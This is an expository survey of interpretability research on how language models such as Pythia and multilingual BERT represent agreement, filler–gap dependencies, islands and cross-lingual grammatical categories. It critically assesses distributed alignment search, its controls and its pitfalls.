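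Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The rule first checks each pair and then compares the results. Distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in the first layer, while the best alignment with sets of neurons reached 73%.

### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used 29 grammatical tasks, 28 of them adapted from an earlier collection of tests called SyntaxGym, to compare DAS with other ways of choosing the direction. Each example is a pair of grammatical sentence beginnings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (followed by "is") and "The authors near the senators" (followed by "are").

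Their measure of a swap's effect compares the two words before and after it:

log [ p(is) / p(are) ] before the swap − log [ p(is) / p(are) ] after the swap

Here the base has the singular subject. If "is" is eight times as likely as "are" before the swap and a quarter as likely afterwards, the effect is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5. An effect of 0 means the swap left the odds unchanged. The effect is the numerator of the sufficiency score that Yao and colleagues used for Pythia-1B. Sufficiency divides it by the effect of actually changing the subject. The odds measure omits this division, so it has no natural maximum.

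The researchers tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every layer and every part of the sentence, they used 400 examples to find a direction and 100 others to measure its effect. A method's score is the effect of its direction at the best part of the sentence in each layer, averaged over the layers.

They also had to check how much DAS could achieve by force. A variant of DAS was already known to produce large effects in networks with random weights. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted the control tasks used for probes, replacing the two correct continuations with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the control words. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

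| What the swap changes | All tasks: effect | All tasks: selectivity | Agreement: effect | Agreement: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.78 | 6.26 |
| Difference between the two average activations | 3.17 | 3.09 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
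| The whole activation | 4.23 | 4.29 | 4.91 | 6.27 |

The agreement columns are for subjects followed by a prepositional phrase. DAS has by far the largest effects, but accounting for the control words removes much of its lead. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the linear probe is on average more selective than DAS. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

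Selectivity can be higher than the effect, because a swap sometimes moves the control words in the wrong direction. For agreement, the control words are also not entirely arbitrary, because "give" is a plural verb form and a real change in the subject's number may well affect it.

In the last row of the table, replacing the whole activation has a smaller effect than changing one direction, even though it gives the network everything it computed for the source at that position. The gap is modest for agreement but large on one task about misleading sentence openings ("While the students dressed the comedian who told bad jokes"), where DAS scores 22.09 and replacing the whole activation scores 3.20. The gap may be harmless if the whole activation includes parts that oppose the change, like the five neurons in Pythia-1B that work against the correct verb. But changing one direction may also have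 put the network into a state that neither sentence would produce.

Arora and colleagues also followed two tasks through the training of Pythia-1B. One concerned "any", which needs a negative context. It can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" calls for "some". In the trained model, information about the negation passes to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. At training step 1,000, only the first word and the main verb mattered. "Has" also mattered by step 2,000, and "that" by step 3,000. The mechanism for the other task, which involved filler–gap dependencies, also developed in stages. But DAS found some effect at every point, even before training began.

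### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can change the output as predicted although the network doesn't store the variable in that direction. An invented network with three coordinates shows the problem:

- Coordinate u is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it.
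- Coordinate v is 0 for every ordinary sentence, though later layers would respond to it strongly if it changed.
- Coordinate w is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and later layers use it to choose the verb.

The network picks a plural verb if 3v + w is positive. It actually encodes number in w. A singular base has the activation (−1, 0, −1), and a plural source has (1, 0, 1).

The next swap is along the direction halfway between u and v, which is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source is higher than the base along this direction because of u. The formula spreads the difference over both coordinates, and the new activation is (0, 1, −1). The sum 3v + w rises from −1 to 2, so the network produces a plural verb. Half of the direction is u, which carries information that the network does not use. The other half is v, which affects the verb but does not change in ordinary sentences. Makelov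 and colleagues call a component like v a dormant pathway. An observer who saw the verb change would wrongly conclude that the direction encodes the subject's number.

Replacing the whole activation in this network gives a sum of only 1, and so does swapping w alone. DAS is optimized to find the largest effect, so it would select the misleading direction over the true one. The same problem could explain some of the high DAS scores in CausalGym, although high scores alone can't prove it.

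Swapping each coordinate separately exposes the illusion. Swapping u alone doesn't change the output because no later layer uses it, and swapping v alone has no effect because v is the same in both sentences. Only w changes the output when swapped by itself. This check is harder in a real network, where nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand, but a researcher can still test whether the part of a direction that affects the output also varies between ordinary singular and plural sentences. Makelov and colleagues don't reject swaps of this kind, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one.

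In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit. Later layers rarely use everything that varies with the subject's number, so a direction learned from real activations will often include something they don't use. That is harmless by itself, but the conclusion fails when the effect depends on something like v, which doesn't vary across ordinary sentences.

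### Maps that can fit any rule

DAS rotates an activation and swaps some of the resulting coordinates, so its alignment maps are linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any network can be matched perfectly to any rule, given five assumptions:

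- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with strings of text.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if its calculations have unlimited precision.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
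- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the rule's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify a sentence from its activation, work out the value of the rule's variable for that sentence, and write that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it can turn the altered coordinates back into an activation that makes the later layers produce whatever the rule predicts, so the map is applying the rule instead of the network.

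Rules A and B both give the right verbs, so the theorem applies to both. One map would show that a network computes the number of the subject, and another would show that the same network compares the two nouns. The swaps meant to distinguish the rules would succeed for both.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps to see whether they can be learned in practice. Their language task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The rule's only variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested four sizes of Pythia model, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and used small invertible neural networks as non-linear maps.

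With these maps, the rule fitted all four models perfectly before any training, when the models could not do the task. It also fitted the trained versions of the two smallest models to some extent, although they never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that gets the answers right. With linear maps, by contrast, the rule came close to a perfect fit for the largest model only at the end of training, and the maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

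Non-linear maps also made it harder to tell where a network computes something. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the first layer well and the third badly, which suggests that the network has finished comparing the pairs by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Their accuracy still exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

The exception was a rule that copies the first object into a variable and leaves all the comparisons for later. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the maps being too small, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

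They also acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. The trained maps did work on unseen pairs, but these were of the same kind as the training pairs. A map that scores well only through memorisation should do worse on sentences built differently.

### Several explanations for one network

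Even without such extreme maps, a network may fit more than one rule. Sutter and colleagues cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) discusses the same problem for minds and machines in general, and warns that looser limits on the mapping may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

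Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should stop looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their question. Similarly, "the head carries the subject's number" and a list of neurons can both be correct descriptions of Pythia-1B. Williams and colleagues would judge each description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

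But rules A and B require the network to compute different quantities before it chooses a verb, so they are not two levels of one description. If the choice between them depended only on which map a researcher trained, a linguist could learn nothing from either result about how the network handles agreement.

Searching within an aligned subspace can sometimes show whether it encodes a relation or only the items being related. Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". Their rule had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and they found a perfect fit using DAS. But the aligned subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. It therefore encoded the two words separately, and later layers compared them. The same search in the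 network that compares pairs of objects found no such split.

For agreement, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that a subspace holds the subject's number when it holds the subject noun itself. Swapping "key" for "keys" would then change the verb as rule A predicts, even if the network had not yet separated number from the rest of the word. A single direction has little room to encode the identities of hundreds of nouns, which is a good reason to prefer it to a larger subspace when one direction is enough.

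### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. They are too weak for the name-tag trick, and in Sutter and colleagues' language task they separated trained models from untrained ones. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and the curved probe that recovered more links from multilingual BERT is one reason to doubt that they do. A linear map may therefore miss a rule that the network follows, but allowing more flexible maps risks finding rules that it doesn't follow. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

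Even when restricted to linear maps, a search can appear to find a rule in a network that doesn't carry it out. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because it then had more random structure to search. The activations of modern language models have thousands of coordinates, so a search through them needs a control.

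Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, show what careful practice now looks like. They learn a single direction at each layer and position, and evaluate it on 100 new sentence pairs. They then add three further tests:

- With random labels, "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car" lead to "dog" and "run" in place of "is" and "are". A direction specific to agreement should have little effect on these words.
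- With other constructions, they take the direction learned for verb agreement and try it on pronoun gender and filler–gap dependencies, where it should do nothing.
- With new grammatical labels, they keep the sentence beginnings but test continuations that played no part in training. Here the direction should still work.

In all four models that Boguraev and colleagues studied, the directions had larger effects on the intended construction than on random labels or other constructions, even when the directions were applied to other languages. The random labels have the same flaw as in CausalGym. "The men beside the car run" is grammatical, so a true number direction should make "run" more likely, which makes this control stricter than necessary for agreement.

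A direction should also work in constructions it was not trained on, if the rule covers them. For example, a direction learned from "The guard behind the managers" should also control the verb after "The guard that hated the manager". If it doesn't, the network may have separate mechanisms for the two, or the direction may be specific to the training sentences. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, use DAS to compare constructions in this way.

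Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using linguistic theory to limit the maps as well. They would allow only subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, treat those rules as hypotheses about the network's causal structure, and test them for necessity and sufficiency. They would also measure how localised the representations are.

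The examples come from the sounds of Turkish. An "n" before "g" becomes "ŋ", the sound at the end of "sing", so "sen" plus "ge" gives "seŋge". Before "d" it stays "n", as in "sende". If a network has a feature for this rule, removing the feature should produce "senge", and switching it on before "d" should produce "seŋde". The network would not normally produce either form, so it would be hard to get both by accident.

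The proposal would make many false discoveries less likely, but it leaves unclear how to translate "consistent with a linguistic rule" into a restriction on directions in a space of thousands of coordinates. Also, if researchers admit only maps that fit rules linguists already have, they can confirm or reject those rules in a network but are unlikely to discover one that nobody had thought of.

Linguistic theory may be more useful as a source of competing rules. In the agreement pairs of both CausalGym and the multilingual study, the second noun is the same in the base and the source, so rules A and B always predict the same verb, as in the first row of the table of predictions. This doesn't matter at the subject, because a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached the second noun and can't have compared the two. But at the last word before the verb, where the model predicts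 the verb, a direction could pass all of these controls without showing which rule the network follows. Sources such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" would separate the two rules, and they are no harder to generate than the current pairs.

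## Intervention studies of questions, relative clauses and islands

Rules A and B describe one kind of sentence, but linguists also make claims that cover many constructions at once. The best-known case is the filler–gap dependency, as in "I know who the man liked", which has a gap after "liked". The same gap occurs in relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), in clefts, which single out one phrase ("It was the boy that the man liked"), and in topicalisation, which moves a phrase to the front to make it the topic ("The boy, the man liked").

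### One dependency or many

Speakers use questions to ask for information, and relative clauses to help identify someone or something. Many syntacticians nevertheless treat these constructions as a single kind of dependency, as Chomsky did in "On Wh-Movement" (1977), because they are subject to the same restrictions, including the same islands. In all of them, the filler can also be more than a clause away from its gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

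Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt give examples of one restriction that applies to several constructions in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). A phrase such as "the claim that humans need syntax" is an island, so the question "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is ungrammatical. The cleft "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" is also ungrammatical, and the same restriction applies to topicalisation and even some comparatives. A grammar that treats all of these as one dependency can state the restriction once, whereas a grammar with a separate rule for each construction would have to repeat it in every rule, and the agreement between the rules would be a coincidence.

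If a network trained only to predict words also handles these constructions with one mechanism, that would show that a learner can arrive at the linguists' analysis from text, without anyone building it in. If the network has a separate mechanism for each, then a system can produce much the same sentences without the unified analysis. Neither result would show whether human speakers use one mechanism or several.

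A network's output doesn't show whether it learned each filler–gap construction separately or uses one mechanism for all of them. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) found that language models assign a higher probability to a gap after a filler, and that this effect weakens inside islands. In *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin found that recurrent networks learn some filler–gap constructions better than others. The networks might learn each construction separately, but a network with a single mechanism could produce the same pattern by applying it less reliably in rare constructions.

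### Moving a gap from one construction to another

In their 2025 study of English, Boguraev and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each sentence beginning with a filler has a partner without one, and the two require different next words. The last column gives the number of examples they counted in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

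| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Next word | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him | 308 (with "wonder") |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him | |
| Main question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
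| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the boy | 6 |

Each construction also came in a version with "what" or an inanimate noun, and in versions with two clauses. At every layer and word position, the researchers used DAS to learn one direction that carries the difference between the two columns. They then tested the direction on a construction it was not learned from. For example, a direction learned from clefts can be tested on "I know that the man likes". If the swap makes a full stop more likely than "him" there, the two constructions share at least part of a mechanism.

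One control was subject–verb agreement across similar words ("The boy that the man liked is"), which depends on number, not on whether there is a filler. The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, as in "Today that boy liked" and "Once some man ran". The expected continuations are "him" and a full stop respectively, as in the filler–gap sentences, but neither sentence has a filler. A direction that only made full stops more likely would affect this control too.

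In single-clause sentences, directions learned from the other constructions had significantly larger effects than either control at every position. The next table shows how much the effects depended on whether the training set included the test construction and whether training and test sentences matched in animacy. The values are calculated from the researchers' regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They use CausalGym's log-odds scale and are for the best layer at each position.

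| Position | Construction included | Construction left out | Same animacy | Different animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 2.60 | 1.26 | 3.01 | 0.85 |
| "the" | 3.26 | 2.14 | 3.21 | 2.19 |
| Noun | 2.29 | 1.45 | 2.47 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 9.32 | 8.80 | 11.19 | 6.93 |

At the verb, where the model predicts whether an object follows, leaving a construction out of training made no significant difference, which is the study's best evidence for a shared mechanism. Animacy mattered much more, although no standard account of filler–gap dependencies distinguishes "who" from "what" in this way. Boguraev and colleagues compare this effect to the finding in psychology that people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of the words are the same. There may be a simpler explanation, at least at the verb. In four of the seven constructions, changing the animacy also changes the competing next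 word from "him" to "it", and a direction trained to suppress "him" may suppress "it" less.

### Frequency, filler type and clause boundaries

Directions found in common constructions tended to work in other constructions, though this trend was weak, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions found in others. Boguraev and colleagues infer that models build robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this account well, since they are rare and look like questions.

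Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but transferred poorly to the others, and topicalisation is rare but gained little from other constructions. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences. A relative clause sits inside a noun phrase, unlike the other six constructions, and topicalisation is the only one they class as having a full phrase as its filler. Their regression supports the general idea that grammatical similarity helps transfer. Transfer was stronger between constructions with the same type of filler, but only at the filler and at "the". It was stronger at every position when the two constructions sat inside the same kind of phrase. Still, with seven constructions and four grammatical properties, it is easy to find some property that accounts for an exception.

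The results for sentences with more than one clause fit standard theory least well. Syntacticians assume that the dependency in "I know who the man liked" is the same as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", regardless of the difference in length. Directions from one-clause sentences worked in the longer ones as far as "the nurse", where a model reading from left to right can't yet tell the two types apart. Their effect fell sharply at "said" and recovered only partly by "liked". The model therefore seems to process a one-clause question more like a one-clause cleft than like a longer question.

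### The objection from similar surface forms

Lidz and Howitt accept that language models may sometimes use the same internal networks for different filler–gap constructions. They object that the finding, and even the method behind it, depends on constructions with very similar surface forms. The table of constructions supports their objection. "Who the man liked" appears in four of the seven, and all seven have a missing direct object right after the verb. The method requires this similarity because researchers must know which positions correspond across sentences.

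A much simpler rule than the linguists' would therefore pass the test: if a question word or an extra noun phrase comes before a subject and its verb, don't expect an object. The controls rule out a direction for full stops or grammatical number, but not this simpler rule.

Lidz and Howitt argue for one dependency on the grounds that constructions that look different respect the same islands. One is the "tough" construction, as in "Syntax is easy to ignore", where "syntax" is understood as the object of "ignore". In earlier work, Howitt and other colleagues trained recurrent networks on extra clefts. The networks then respected islands in clefts but lost their sensitivity to islands in tough constructions, which is the opposite of what a learner with one general rule should do.

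Futrell and Mahowald's general reply to critics is that a system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as people who learn language from sound can represent more than sound patterns. This answers the claim that such models could never have abstract syntax, but we need the experiments to tell whether they have it in this case.

### Three attention heads in Pythia-1B

Patching individual attention heads and layers, instead of learning directions, can at least show which components implement a mechanism that several constructions share. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, using the same seven constructions but a much larger vocabulary, with several possible fillers and next words for each.

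In Pythia-1B, the same three heads (L7H5, L7H6 and L9H2) carry information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. Neurons in the early layers process the filler, the heads move the result to the verb, and neurons in later layers turn it into a prediction. A different head, L13H7, carries the subject's number. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also share heads across constructions, though at different depths.

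Kumon and Yanaka also tested negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "Any" can follow "No student", "if the guest eats" or "the fastest kid that had liked", and linguists have looked for a single property that these contexts share. Patching found no common mechanism. With "no", the information moved in earlier layers, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different components. So the method doesn't always find a shared mechanism where linguists have proposed one. But the contexts for "any" also look much less alike than the seven filler–gap constructions, so Lidz and Howitt would predict this difference in results.

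In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the output of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Strengthening the heads improved accuracy on filler–gap sentences, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. Accuracy also improved on gaps in subject position, gaps after prepositions and longer-distance dependencies. The patching sentences had contained none of these, so the heads are evidently not tied to one template.

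Strengthening these heads also improved subject–verb agreement, but only in sentences where a prepositional phrase or relative clause comes between subject and verb, so the heads are not specific to filler–gap dependencies either. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that they capture hierarchical structure more generally. But the heads could instead only carry information past intervening words, which would help with both kinds of dependency without representing that structure.

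Accuracy on islands did not noticeably improve. This is the most important failure for the argument about a unified dependency, since linguists unify the constructions in large part because they share islands. The three heads may carry the information to the verb that a filler still needs a gap, while other components determine whether a gap is allowed there.

Kumon and Yanaka also applied DAS, but the directions it found failed on sentences with new words and new templates, while patching gave consistent results. The comparison is not quite even because patching takes a fresh activation from each new pair and so has nothing to overfit. Still, Boguraev and colleagues' earlier tests of DAS directions used new sentences from templates like those used in training, so some of the transfer they measured may not extend to more varied English.

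### How "and" can block a gap

The rule that a spare noun phrase removes the need for an object predicts a gap even inside an island, so islands are a better test of whether a model has learned more than this rule. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) studied the island described by Ross's Coordinate Structure Constraint, which forbids moving a phrase out of only one of two parts joined by "and". This island is less strict than textbooks suggest. The constraint correctly excludes "I know what he hates art and loves", but people usually accept "I know what he looked down and saw", which has the same structure.

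Abigail Fergus and colleagues had collected ratings of 46 such verb phrases from 442 people, on a scale from 1 to 7, and found a gradual range instead of two groups. Boguraev and Mahowald adapted 33 of the phrases and tested 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each phrase they measured how strongly the model connected "what" to a gap:

L = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(. | what) − S(. | that)]

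S is the surprisal of the next word (higher for less likely words) after the version of the sentence with "what" or "that". In an invented example, "it" has a surprisal of 3 and a full stop 8 after "I know that she looked down and saw". With "what" in place of "that", the values are 9 and 2, so L is (9 − 3) − (2 − 8) = 12. For "drank whiskey and played", the values might again be 3 and 8 after "that", but 7 and 8 after "what". L is then only 4, because both continuations are unlikely after "what".

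L correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model. This is a close match for models not trained on the ratings, and a rule that only permits or forbids the gap could not produce it.

The researchers then learned directions in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B, from plain questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to phrases such as "went back and got". The directions worked better for phrases with higher L. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their ordinary filler–gap mechanism for all the phrases, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

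The first half of this conclusion is well supported. If acceptable phrases had their own mechanism, directions from plain questions should have failed on them. The evidence for blocking is weaker, because the two measures are nearly the same quantity. If a swap carried over every difference between the "what" and "that" sentences, it would change the log odds by exactly L, provided that both measures used the same next words. A weak effect in an island therefore mostly duplicates the finding that the model treats "what" and "that" alike there, and does not show that anything has blocked the mechanism.

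The researchers next looked for the blocking itself. They trained DAS on pairs such as "I saw what she looked down and saw" and *"I saw what she baked cookies and won". The swap had to make the second sentence behave like the first. They used eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable phrases, keeping two of each for testing. The resulting directions, the "drawbridges" of the paper's title, worked on the held-out phrases. They also tended to order all 33 phrases by L, including those with intermediate ratings, which were not used in training.

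Some effect appeared as early as the first verb, before "and". The first verbs differ in kind. In the examples, "looked" has no object, while "baked" and "hates" do. A simple classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb phrase sorted all 16 training phrases correctly. So a drawbridge might represent either the island's status or a property of the first verb phrase that correlates with it.

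To find out what the direction encodes, Boguraev and Mahowald measured where 100,000 short extracts from Project Gutenberg books fell along GPT-2's direction at "and" in layer 6. Phrases like "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see" fell near the acceptable end, as did "to" expressing a purpose and "for" introducing a consequence. Phrases like "meat and bread" and "books and papers" fell near the unacceptable end, as did "or" and "nor". The researchers propose that "and" has two kinds of representation, one that relates one event to another in phrases that allow a gap, much as "to" does in "went to buy", and one that merely lists items in islands.

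They describe this analysis as qualitative and noisy, and say they can't rule out a simpler cue, such as whether the first verb takes an object. The examples suggest an even simpler cue: whether the word right before "and" is a noun. It is a noun in "baked cookies and won", "hates art and loves" and "drank whiskey and played", but an adverb in "looked down and saw" and "went back and got". A direction that encoded only this cue would separate these phrases, and would also put "meat and bread" at one end and "crept up and stolen" at the other. "Went to the store and bought" could distinguish the explanations, because it has a noun before "and" but allows a gap.

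### Models trained on a child's supply of words

Pythia models are trained on far more text than any child hears, so a shared mechanism in them shows little about how children learn one. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the transfer experiment on a model with GPT-2's architecture trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has encountered by age 12. The text included speech to children, conversations, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

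The researchers chose main questions, which children hear often, and topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children. At 19 points in training, the researchers learned directions from one construction and tested them on both.

After 1 million tokens, the effect was about 0.8 on the log-odds scale. It was still only about 3 after 10 million and passed 8 at around 50 million. These are the effects at 100 million:

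| Learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Most of the effect therefore carried over to the other construction, and matching animacy helped, as in the larger models. Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to help the rare one more than the reverse, but they found the opposite. This asymmetry disappeared later in training. Part of the loss between constructions may also come from punctuation, since a question ends with a question mark and topicalisation with a full stop, and the researchers acknowledge that this could affect their results.

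Desai and Nair's main argument compares when children and the model learn filler–gap dependencies. Children show some sensitivity to them at about 18 months and have robust knowledge of them between the ages of 3 and 5. The model's effect was weak after ten million tokens, which correspond to the input of a child between 2 and 5. Desai and Nair conclude that predicting words is not enough to learn the dependency from a child's input, and that children also need biases specific to language.

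The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The thresholds for a weak or strong effect come from Pythia models, and an effect of 3 in a small model is difficult to compare with how long an infant looks at a picture. The model also learned only from text, with no people or objects to connect it to. The study does show that this architecture needs tens of millions of words before a single direction has a strong effect, though a better learner might need fewer.

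In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) quotes a more optimistic conclusion from his work with Wilcox and Levy, that models learn much about filler–gap dependencies and islands from "even a childhood's quantity of linguistic input", though with some failures. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a childhood's input can mean everything up to age 12, whereas Lidz and Howitt compare models with a child of 18 months. Desai and Nair did not test islands, so it is unknown whether a model of this size has anything like a drawbridge.

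### Findings that were not hypotheses

Linguists had held for decades that questions, clefts and relative clauses share a dependency, and this was the hypothesis behind the transfer experiments. The researchers also predicted that frequency and animacy would matter, and chose the four grammatical properties in their regression from existing descriptions of the constructions.

The poor transfer between short and long questions was unexpected. It could suggest a hypothesis about speakers, for instance that hearing a one-clause question does little to prepare a listener for a two-clause one. So far, however, it has been observed only in Pythia models on a set of templates, and the same pattern would appear if the DAS directions failed on new templates.

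The hypothesis about "and" is the strongest candidate for a discovery. Boguraev and Mahowald supplied two groups of verb phrases and no labels for "and", and they found the distinction by reading the extracts. But linguists had drawn this distinction before. In 1967, Ross suggested that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy", so its "and" is not a true conjunction. Schmerling argued against this analysis in 1975. In 2002, Andrew Kehler proposed that a gap is possible when the two events form a natural sequence or one causes the other, but not when they are merely parallel.

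Boguraev and Mahowald add that the difference is a matter of degree and belongs to the meaning of "and" itself. Speakers could confirm or refute this claim, but no one has yet tested it on them. It is not yet a rule, because it doesn't specify how relational an "and" must be before a gap becomes acceptable, and the only way to measure how relational it is in a new phrase is to run GPT-2. A linguist could start by classifying new verb phrases with Kehler's relations, collecting ratings for them, and checking whether GPT-2's direction predicts those ratings better than Kehler's categories do.

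## Intervention and probing studies across languages

The hypothesis about "and" concerns one English word. A general theory of grammar, as Chomsky conceived it, says which grammars a human language can have, so it needs categories that hold across languages. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects can't apply to both English and Basque unless "subject" means the same thing in both, which isn't obvious. English treats "the lawyer" the same way in "The lawyer chased the dog" and "The lawyer arrived", but Basque gives the lawyer who arrives the same case as the dog that is chased.

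A model trained on many languages could learn a separate mechanism for each or use one for several. If a single mechanism determined verb forms in English, Russian and Farsi, the model would have found, without grammatical labels, something these languages share, and linguists could consider it a candidate for a general category. But the model might also share the mechanism only because one set of weights has to serve every language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà carried an agreement direction over from English to Spanish, so their evidence of sharing covers only two languages.

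### Early evidence from probes

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. For each of eleven of these languages, they trained a probe on the other ten and tested it on the one left out. On average, the probes found 70.4% of the grammatical links between words in the left-out language, compared with 76.8% for probes trained on that language and about 55% for the better of two simple baselines. For Chinese, they found only 51.3%, 7 points above the baseline.

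Universal Dependencies is designed to keep the trees of different languages parallel, which may account for some of this transfer. A second finding depends less on the annotation. For each pair of linked words, Chi and colleagues subtracted one transformed vector from the other and plotted the differences. The probe was trained without the names of the grammatical relations, but links of the same kind formed clusters that spanned several languages. The clusters mostly matched the standard relations, but adjectives before the noun were separate from adjectives after it, and "the", "a", "my" and "this" belonged to different groups although all four are annotated as determiners. Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and could not show that BERT uses them.

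In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) used the same multilingual BERT to train small classifiers in 24 languages to distinguish the subjects of verbs like "chased" from their objects. Classifiers trained on one language averaged 82.6% accuracy in another. The researchers then tested them on the subjects of verbs without objects, like "arrived", which were not in the training data. Most classifiers classified these nouns as subjects. Those trained on Basque, or on Hindi and Urdu, which partly follow the Basque pattern, were more likely to classify them as objects, even in other languages.

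The classifiers also relied on meaning. They were more likely to label a noun as a subject if it referred to a living thing, and they gave no clear classification for the subjects of passive sentences, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". The category that transfers between languages may therefore be closer to "the one who acts" than to "subject". English agreement requires the grammatical notion, because the verb in "The keys were stolen" agrees with "keys" even though the keys do not act.

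### Shared features for number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that languages share. They studied the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each language and each concept, such as plural number or past tense, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its output. Two languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so a model apparently doesn't need balanced training text to develop shared features.

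Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

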